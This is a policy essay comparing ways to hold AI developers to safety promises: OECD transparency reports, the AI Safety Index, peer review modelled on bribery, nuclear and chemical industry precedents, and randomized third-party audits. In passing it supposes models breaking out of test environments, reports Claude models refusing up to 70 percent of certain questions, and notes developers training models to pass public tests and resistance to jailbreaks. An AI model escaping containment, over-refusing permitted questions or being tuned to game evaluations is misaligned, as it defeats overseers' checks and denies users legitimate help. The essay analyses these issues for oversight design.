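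The original questions fall into seven groups, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. They cover how an organization identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it tells the public, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it pays for, and what it does for the public good. Organizations can submit a report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update it every year.

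Nineteen organizations took part in the first publication, in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with telecommunications companies, small consultancies and Fayston Preparatory School. Meta, Nvidia and xAI were absent, so the list included only half of the companies that later signed the White House accord. The OECD now counts 25 reports in the first round.

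The OECD publishes and analyzes the reports, but its descriptions of the process include no step for checking answers against evidence. Publication therefore doesn't assure readers that a report is true or that the practices it describes are good enough. Organizations also face no penalty for not reporting.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes the first round of reports, in which organizations chose what to disclose about themselves. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society. Tools for labeling AI-generated content were mostly still at the pilot stage. Several participants said that writing the report was useful in itself, because technical, legal and executive teams had to agree on who was responsible for what.

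The analysts also found that the reports were not always comparable. On transparency, for instance, companies that serve consumers pointed to documents they publish about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Outsiders can read the documents but not the contracts, so they cannot tell which company discloses more.

Two developers with similar businesses can also give answers that are hard to compare. In a hypothetical example, a question asks how each developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Developer A replies that internal and outside experts extensively red-team every major model. Developer B replies that two outside groups tested its latest model for ten days and found 17 problems, and that B fixed 14 of them before release. B has admitted to releasing a model with three known problems, but A could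 have given the same answer even if it had released a model with thirty or had never counted them.

Ranking companies by the problems they admit would put B last. Participants in the first round strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because it could penalize honesty and discourage companies from taking part. They are right about open-ended answers like these, but their objection is weaker if every company has to answer in the same units. If companies were asked for the number of outside groups, the days of access, the problems found and the problems fixed, A would have to give those figures or visibly leave them out.

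Version 2.0 of the framework moves some way in this direction. The OECD (2026) launched it in Paris on 28 May and demonstrated it on 2 June, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The form is simpler and more structured, with separate questions for organizations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use them, so a preparatory school no longer has to answer the same set of questions as OpenAI. It also takes account of AI agents and links to a catalog of testing tools. The OECD planned to use reports received by 1 September in its next analysis.

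The revision was mainly meant to attract more organizations, especially small and medium-sized businesses. By the launch, more than 50 had promised to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic, which had reported in the first round, was not on that list. Wider membership may spread good habits, but it does little to help anyone compare the few companies that build the most capable models. The OECD also announced no verification to go with the new form.

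### The AI Safety Index

Outside groups can make the comparisons that companies avoid. Researchers compared companies on the 2023 White House commitments using fixed yes-or-no indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead relies on expert judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth.

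The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, using company documents, research papers, safety tests and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Seven experts then read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them by area and then overall.

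| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence of good practice, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The grades therefore measure both candor and safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, must assume official reports are truthful, and can't assess how well companies protect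 their model weights.

Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, and a C+ is worth 2.3. If all seven reviewers had graded it in all six areas, raising three or four of those 42 grades by one step would have kept it at C+. Some reviewers graded only some areas, so fewer changes might have been enough. Since the winter, the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct.

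Mistral objected to the whole approach. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit because one indicator concerns protection against customers retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is much harder to provide when they can download the model. But Mistral can publish a safety framework even though its models are open, and that was the reviewers' first recommendation. Tests of behavior also give the objection little support. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a new tracker of how models act as autonomous agents.

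Axios noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, which is a reason to read their justifications as well as the letter grades, especially on existential safety, where no company got better than a D+. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a company could decline to sign and still keep every safety promise it has made.

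The index is meant to work through "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and it does attract press attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) is one of many articles about the winter edition. There is much less evidence that the grades change conduct. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half of the companies now take part, after almost no interest at first. Wider participation does increase disclosure, though xAI did not submit answers in 2026.

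Changes in the companies' safety practices are harder to attribute to the index. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover more risks. But the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, which gave both companies another reason to act. Since the index first appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and the reviewers criticized them for this. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its implied commitment to pause, yet it kept its C+ and first place. If a company can rewrite its most demanding promise without losing a letter grade, the scorecard has done little to discourage the change.

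### How companies can game a score

**Collecting easy points** is the simplest method. Members of the Global Compact added policies and programs while the problems that were expensive to fix grew, and an AI developer could likewise publish a whistleblowing policy that its managers ignore. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index saw something similar at Meta, whose written policy scored reasonably well although the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A scorer can limit the damage by grading policies and conduct separately and never letting points for one make up for the other.

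A developer can make a rate look better by changing the denominator, even when nothing has improved. Suppose its models break out of their test environments 12 times in 1,000 hours of testing, a rate of 1.2 per hundred hours. If the developer adds 3,000 hours of easy tests that produce no breakouts, the rate falls to 0.3. Scorers should therefore ask for the raw count and the list of tests as well as the rate.

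When only severe events count, it is tempting to **reclassify them as minor**. Christensen and colleagues looked for this by checking whether minor citations rose as severe ones fell. The same check would work for AI incidents, but only if companies also record the ones they consider minor. A company can also **choose a friendly evaluator** and report the result as outside testing. For this reason, the institute's latest survey includes questions about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company.

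Behavioral tests avoid some of these problems because a developer can embellish a document more easily than a model's conduct. However, once the test questions are public, a developer can train its model to pass them without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Scorers can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Choosing weights involves a similar trade-off. When a scorer publishes fixed weights, anyone can recalculate the result, but companies can also see which points are easiest to earn. The AI Safety Index lets reviewers set the weights within each area and keeps their individual grades confidential. This makes it harder for companies to target particular points, but a company that thinks its grade is wrong cannot find out which judgment to dispute.

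## Review by peers

A scorecard depends on what a company chooses to publish. In peer review, other members of the group can visit the company and ask how it does the work. Governments and industries have reviewed their peers for decades, with results that range from probably useful to possibly harmful.

### The Working Group on Bribery

In the early 1990s, many European governments let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. The United States had outlawed such bribes in 1977, and American companies complained of losing contracts to rivals that still paid them. Years of American lobbying led to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997. Its members promise to outlaw bribery of foreign officials by their companies and to prosecute offenders. Forty-six countries now belong, and they review each other through the Working Group on Bribery, which cannot fine a country that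 breaks its promise.

The reviews have become more demanding with each phase, as the OECD (2024) explains. Phase 1 checked whether a country's laws met the convention's standard, and Phase 2 examined the institutions that apply those laws. Phase 3, which began in 2010, concentrated on whether they were catching anyone. Phase 4 still focuses on enforcement but adapts its questions to each country. The OECD (2020) sets out its procedure in detail:

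1. The country answers a standard questionnaire and further questions written for it.
2. Two other members act as lead examiners. Where possible, one has a similar legal system. Each normally sends two experts, ideally including a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption.
3. The experts and OECD staff spend two to four days in the country and compare what they hear from officials, judges, companies and civil society groups. Government representatives may attend the sessions with outsiders but should not intervene.
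4. The examiners and staff draft a report, the country comments on it, and the whole group debates it in private over three readings.
5. The group adopts the report by "consensus minus one". The country under review can have its objections printed but has no veto. The OECD publishes the report, and the country must post a translated summary on a government website within two months.
6. Within two years, the country reports on every recommendation. The group then publishes a verdict on each one: implemented, partially implemented or not implemented.

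A country that falls too far short may have to be evaluated again. The group can also demand a report at every meeting, write to the country's ministers or send a delegation to see them. It can even warn the public that companies from that country may deserve extra scrutiny, which comes close to a penalty because it threatens the companies' business.

Each member examines two others during a cycle of five to seven years and pays its own experts' travel costs, so the system needs only a small permanent staff.

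### Pressure on the people in the room

In 2015, 74 of the 192 delegates and OECD staff invited to take a survey about the group responded. Most thought it worked well as a forum, and 84 percent agreed that without it they would struggle to learn what other countries were doing about foreign bribery. About 76 percent thought it exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely. Just under 70 percent said the same about promoting learning, and 51 percent about exerting public pressure. Ninety percent of those who answered the question felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations they had received.

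A researcher also interviewed 17 participants between 2014 and 2020, and they explained why this pressure often achieved little. It was felt mainly by the delegates, who had to face their colleagues again three months later. Officials in other ministries, who had never been to a meeting, felt it much less. One delegate told the government about a negative report and found that hardly anyone cared. Some prosecutors had learned how to investigate foreign bribery but lacked the staff and money to do it. Participants repeatedly said that everything depended on political will.

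Scandals sometimes created the political will to act. Germany prosecuted more cases after the engineering company Siemens was caught paying bribes, and Britain rewrote its law after a scandal of its own. In such cases the group had already identified what needed fixing, so reformers had a list of changes ready when ministers were finally willing to make them.

These are the opinions of people who take part in the reviews, and most of those invited did not answer the survey. The enforcement record also suggests that the pressure has limits. By the end of 2024, members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen of the 46 members had never reported a sanction of any kind.

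The United States, the group's most active member, has also pulled back. In 2025 the White House ordered a pause in new criminal cases under the American foreign bribery law, and a Justice Department review closed some existing ones, according to Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*. Bonucci and Daniel (2026), in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*, add that the United States has reduced its engagement with the Working Group. The administration argued that enforcement made American companies less competitive, although under the convention national economic interest must not influence prosecutions. The other members could object but could not make Washington prosecute.

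Bonucci and Daniel, who took part in the group's consultation on its next phase, warn reviewers against the temptation to go easy on a country with a strong record. An established enforcer can retreat quickly, and its own statistics will show this only after a delay. They recommend judging each country by its current direction and checking its figures against press reports and outside observers. The same advice applies to AI developers, so Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index would be a poor reason to review it less often.

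### Less bribery, or different bribers

Prosecutions measure what governments did and don't show whether companies stopped paying bribes. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, looked for a change in the companies' conduct, using alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. Of the 1,445 cases they assembled, they used only the 658 that first came to light outside the company's home country, because a simple count would have made the countries that prosecute most look the most corrupt.

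They then compared companies from countries that had entered Phase 3 with companies from all other countries, before and after entry. Six years after entry, the Phase 3 countries had improved relative to the others by about one case a year per country. They had averaged only 0.74 cases a year before entry, so even ending bribery altogether could not have produced an improvement that large unless bribery would otherwise have grown. Phase 2 reviews had no detectable effect.

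Part of the shift may have come from other companies paying more bribes. If a German company stops bribing officials in a country, a competitor from outside the convention has a better chance of winning the contract there with a bribe. Crippa and colleagues call this leakage. They reasoned that it should be smallest where the two groups of companies seldom compete, so they treated the effect in those markets as a pure reduction and attributed any larger effect elsewhere to leakage.

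| Competition with companies from countries not in Phase 3 | Total shift | Less bribery by reviewed countries' companies | More bribery by their rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 20 | 7 | 13 |

The figures are cases a year for every 10,000 pairings of a company's home country with a country where it might pay bribes. In the most competitive markets, the estimated increase in bribery by rivals was almost twice the reduction. *“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021), which used earlier evidence from Vietnam, also found signs that bribery had moved to companies from countries outside the convention. It found signs that companies from member countries had begun to bribe through intermediaries.

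The split in the table relies on the assumption that reviewed countries' companies cut their bribery equally everywhere. If they cut it more in competitive markets, the leakage was smaller. The researchers' counting method could also exaggerate the whole effect. A country that starts prosecuting its own companies may reach a case before foreign investigators do, and that case then drops out of the count even though someone paid the bribe. Crippa and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, but enforcement by members did rise sharply, from 259 cases in the five years before 2010 to 641 in the five years after.

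That increase also complicates any comparison with AI. The Working Group has no power over governments, but those governments can prosecute companies. The study suggests that unenforced peer review can make governments enforce their laws, and that companies respond to that enforcement. Peers who reviewed an AI developer directly would have to change its conduct without the help of prosecutors. Leakage is a risk for AI too, since the companies in the White House accord compete with developers that have not signed it. If a reviewed company stops selling a dangerous capability, its customers may find another supplier.

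### Friends and rivals at the United Nations

The Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council began in 2008, covers every UN member about once every four and a half years. A government submits a report, and UN staff add a compilation of UN findings and a summary of what outside groups have sent in. The government then meets the other states in Geneva for three and a half hours. Any state may speak, usually for a minute or two, and make recommendations. The government under review "supports" each recommendation or merely "notes" it.

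Governments support about three-quarters of the recommendations they receive, but many of these ask for very little. If an ally recommends that a government "continue its efforts" to educate girls, and a rival recommends that it release a jailed opposition leader, the government can support the first and note the second without changing anything.

The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that states go easier on their strategic partners in these reviews, but that governments are also more receptive to criticism from partners. Excluding every reviewer with ties to the country under review would therefore exclude some of the most persuasive ones.

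The Working Group on Bribery limits favoritism by assigning examiners, sending them to the country under review, and having permanent staff check that similar countries get similar treatment. The whole group also adopts a single report, whereas each recommendation in the Universal Periodic Review belongs only to the state that made it. These safeguards matter for AI because the companies have close ties. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the other signatories of the White House accord and has invested in some of them, so it might be a well-informed examiner but should not be the only one.

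### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities realized that an accident at any company's plant could end nuclear power for all of them, and that year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that name.

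Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They present their findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it has disclosed them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, so executives with badly run plants are exposed in front of the people they compete with for prestige.

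The best-known test of this pressure was Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized its management repeatedly in the 1980s, and the company did little. In March 1987 the federal nuclear regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO judged the company's recovery plan inadequate, and early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, bypassed the company's executives and wrote to its board of directors. The company's chairman and president both left within months.

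Private criticism alone had failed at Peach Bottom for years. It succeeded once the plant was closed and losing money and the criticism reached people who could replace the management. INPO's expertise still made a difference, because a board could dismiss a regulator's complaints as bureaucratic but would find it harder to ignore the rest of the industry.

American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the government tightened its own rules over the same period and every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, leaving no comparison group. INPO's inspectors also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the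 reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the government had noticed.

The utilities had two advantages over AI developers. Most were regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer could not use what he learned to take the host's customers. An accident at one utility would also have hurt all of them. An AI disaster might bring restrictions on every developer, but it might also send one company's customers to its rivals, and that prospect would give the rivals less reason to help prevent it.

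### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety, pollution and relations with local communities. Canadian companies adopted it first, and the main American trade association followed in 1989. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions. Nash observes that trade associations tend to adopt such codes when the public considers an industry unsafe or doesn't trust it to control itself.

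In its early years, the American program had no inspectors like INPO's. Companies assessed their own progress and faced no explicit penalties for falling behind. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. Their slower progress looks worse because they started out dirtier, and dirty plants usually have more cheap ways to improve. Later research on plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants owned by nonmembers, during a period when pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

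*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that could produce such a result. Companies with poor records gain most from a respectable label, so they are keen to join (adverse selection). Once they have the label, they are under less pressure to improve (moral hazard). Each company also benefits from the industry's better reputation even if it leaves the expensive work to others (free riding). Inspections by peers would reduce moral hazard and free riding, because other members could see who was not doing the work.

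The industry changed the program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by pointing to a modernized management system and a mandatory security program that third parties would verify. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) reports that outside certification became compulsory for all members in 2005.

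The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities are under third-party audit and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for nonmembers, the decline is weak evidence that the program works.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King later identified three things successful programs have in common: pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on members, and a forum for revising the rules. INPO had all three, but early Responsible Care lacked the impartial checks. Comparing two programs cannot prove that this explains the difference, since nuclear power also had fewer companies and a much stronger regulator.

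### Pledge and review in the laboratory

In real programs, review operates alongside regulators, insurers and public opinion. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) removed these influences in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* by having 195 German students play a game for money in groups of five.

Each player had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" cost every player €20. If it contributed a larger number, *Q*, the probability of catastrophe was

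(100 − *Q*) / 50

Each chip above 50 therefore lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, which was worth 40 cents to every player, on top of the 5 cents. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, because each red chip contributed gained the group €2.25. But a player did better by keeping a red chip, since contributing it meant giving up €1 and getting back 45 cents.

The players chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In some groups the players also graded each other, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

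Review changed what players promised more than what they did. Groups that graded after the pledges or at the end set targets about 13 chips higher than groups without review. Contributions rose noticeably only in groups that knew the grades would come at the end. Those groups contributed 19 percent more than groups without review, which cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That improvement would be valuable if it were real, but there were only ten groups of each kind, and the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.112).

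When players had seen only pledges, they gave better grades for larger ones. When they graded between the two contributions, only the first contribution affected the grade. When they graded at the end, they gave worse grades to players who had pledged more but contributed the same amount. Players also graded themselves more generously than their peers did, by about a full grade in the later reviews. Reviewing AI developers only on their safety frameworks would be like grading players only on their pledges, and would reward the company that wrote the most impressive document.

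Cooperative players also cut their own contributions when they saw others contribute almost nothing in the first stage. Groups that failed to get past 50 chips had an average of 1.66 such members, compared with 0.09 in the most successful groups. Exposing a laggard can therefore lower everyone else's effort if the group has no way to respond.

The students played for real only once, so they had no reputation to protect in later rounds. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) had 371 participants in Singapore play a related game for 18 rounds, in groups of three. Players earned more by producing more, but their total production raised everyone's risk of losing that round's earnings. Some groups could pledge to limit production, and in some the players awarded each other reputation points. The player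 with the most points had a tree planted in their name.

Players who joined an agreement kept their pledges at least 90 percent of the time. Yet they produced as much as groups that had made no pledges, because most had promised little. The share of pledges that were below the player's previous production was 33.1 percent without peer evaluation and 16.3 percent with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Automatic fines for breaking a pledge did not reduce production either, since players could avoid them by pledging less or not joining.

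This is the shallow compliance that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about, and peer review may encourage it if members write their own promises. Del Ponte and colleagues describe an experiment by Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels in which groups contributed more when they negotiated one commitment for everyone than when each player made a separate one. AI developers mostly make separate commitments, with each company writing its own safety framework and setting its own thresholds. If there were a common minimum, peers could check a company against a standard it had not chosen for itself.

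### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

AI developers have tried something close to peer review at least once. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed the developer's rules well when a user tried to override them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more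 often and made more mistakes.

Both companies published unflattering findings about themselves and each other, and their staff could design tests that few outsiders could. But they examined products and did not check whether either company had kept its promises. Neither could see the other's unreleased models, incident records or decisions about when to release. Each chose its own tests, which makes the two reports hard to compare, and neither committed to a schedule for repeating the tests or fixing what the other had found. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had also released GPT-5 and was already replacing its tested models.

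The exercise was also fragile. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use, but said that access for safety testing would continue. A peer review that relies on a competitor's goodwill can end over an unrelated commercial dispute, which is a reason to put the terms of access in a contract beforehand.

The industry also has a standing organization that could run reviews. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It develops common practices but was not set up to inspect or rate its members. Like Responsible Care in the 1990s, it provides the forum that King recommends but not the impartial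 checks.

### Trade secrets and antitrust law

A developer will not let a rival's engineers read its training methods or copy its model weights. But reviewers can check many promises without doing either. To find out whether a company had disconnected its test environments from the internet, they would need network settings and incident logs, and they could ask an engineer to try to connect while they watched. As a further safeguard, review teams could combine permanent staff with visiting peers, as INPO's do. The staff could hold the sensitive records and show visiting engineers only what a particular question required.

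Antitrust law is a harder limit because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views. Most of those who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

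The suit's allegations are unproven, but they show which kind of review would carry the most legal risk. If five companies examine a sixth and agree that it should delay a model, they have jointly reduced customers' choices, however good their reasons. The risk is probably smaller if they report that the company has not completed a test it promised to run before release, and the company decides by itself what to do. Reviewers should also avoid discussing prices, customers and release dates unless a promise depends on them, and then only the independent staff should see the details. The companies could submit their plan to the Justice Department, which has a procedure for stating in advance whether it intends to challenge such plans.

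There is a precedent for sharing safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared that properly designed exchanges about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But in 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by agreeing not to restrain competition in developing them. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak standard and certify each other against it. An antitrust exemption broad enough to protect every discussion of safety might protect such an agreement too.

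### Private frankness and public pressure

| Review | Who examines | Discussion | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group on Bribery | Experts from two members, then the whole group | Private | The report and the verdict on each recommendation |
| Universal Periodic Review | Any state that wants to speak | Public | All recommendations and replies |
| INPO | Staff and engineers from other utilities | Private | No ratings of individual plants |
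| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | The other company | Private | Each tester's account |

The case for private review is strongest when reviewers need people to volunteer their mistakes, such as a near miss at a reactor or a model that almost escaped a test environment. Publicity also takes up time, and delegates to the Working Group sometimes spend longer negotiating the press release than the report.

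But when a review is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the peers were demanding or indulgent. The public could not have known in 1986 that INPO considered Peach Bottom badly managed. Secrecy is even riskier among AI developers, because they share an interest in avoiding regulation and might agree to say that all is well.

The Working Group's compromise is the most promising for AI. Members talk in private and keep confidential evidence out of the report, but they must publish their conclusions, and the country under review cannot stop them. Reviewers of AI companies could likewise keep near misses and security details private while publishing whether the company had kept each promise, which recommendations it had received, and which it had carried out by the next review. But with only six companies in the accord, two or three that were friendly to the company under review could block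 a report even if that company had no vote. A majority vote, with any dissent printed, would be safer than consensus minus one.

As with an expert committee, the company should have to send someone who can act on the findings. Delegates to the Working Group often could not get their own governments to act, whereas INPO dealt with chief executives and, at Peach Bottom, with the board. An AI developer's chief executive should hear the findings in front of the other chief executives, and the reviewers should send the findings directly to the board committee that the accord requires.

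## Checking reports through audits and outside access

Scorecards, expert panels and peer reviewers rely heavily on what a company chooses to tell them, so a company that searches hard for failures and reports them can look worse than one that doesn't.

Suppose two developers each run 1,000 safety tests on a new model, and each model does something dangerous in 30 of them. One developer reads its logs closely and reports the 24 failures it finds. The other skims its logs and reports the 3 it finds. Neither has lied, but the careful developer's model looks more dangerous to the public. That developer did more work and got worse publicity for it, so it has a good reason to search less thoroughly next year.

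An auditor can correct this impression by reading 200 randomly chosen logs from each company. Each sample should contain about 6 failures. The careful developer will already have reported about 5 of its 6, and the careless one probably no more than one. The auditor can then tell the public that the two models fail about equally often, but that one company notices most of its failures while the other misses nearly all. But a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for one who will read the logs less closely.

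### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The system has sensible safeguards on paper: the regulator must recertify audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false readings can lose its certificate.

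Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that regulators, auditors and factory owners all considered the audits unreliable. One sign of this was that factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

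The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years. It changed four things:

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent technical colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
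4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited some plants still under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements under both systems.

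| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, auditors cheated by reporting readings just under the limit, which passed without looking suspiciously good. For dust and soot from boilers, they reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. The new system reduced this bunching but did not end it.

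Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at plants where the lottery had placed them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per liter. The legal limit was 30, and plants without further wastewater treatment averaged 191. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also inflate the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped.

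The regulator in this experiment could penalize plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent when a reading was only slightly over. This difference probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, so the threat of a penalty backed their honesty too.

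The experiment therefore supports only part of the case for unenforced AI audits. It is strong evidence that better incentives make auditors more truthful, which raises *p*, the chance that outsiders discover a breach. But in Gujarat the regulator imposed *L*, the company's loss if a breach is discovered. Without that loss, the plants might have kept polluting even with more accurate reports.

### Choosing, paying and re-checking the auditor

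Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began. They also explain why the changes depend on each other. A higher fee alone would let auditors keep the extra money without improving their audits, and re-checks alone would still leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since factories might rehire them for it. An audit scheme that copies only the cheapest change is therefore unlikely to get the full result.

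AI developers could copy the central fund most simply by paying into one of their own. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for such a fund, in which the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The forum could collect the money, but it should not choose the auditors, because its members are the companies being audited. An independent body could choose each company's auditor at random after excluding any with a conflict of interest.

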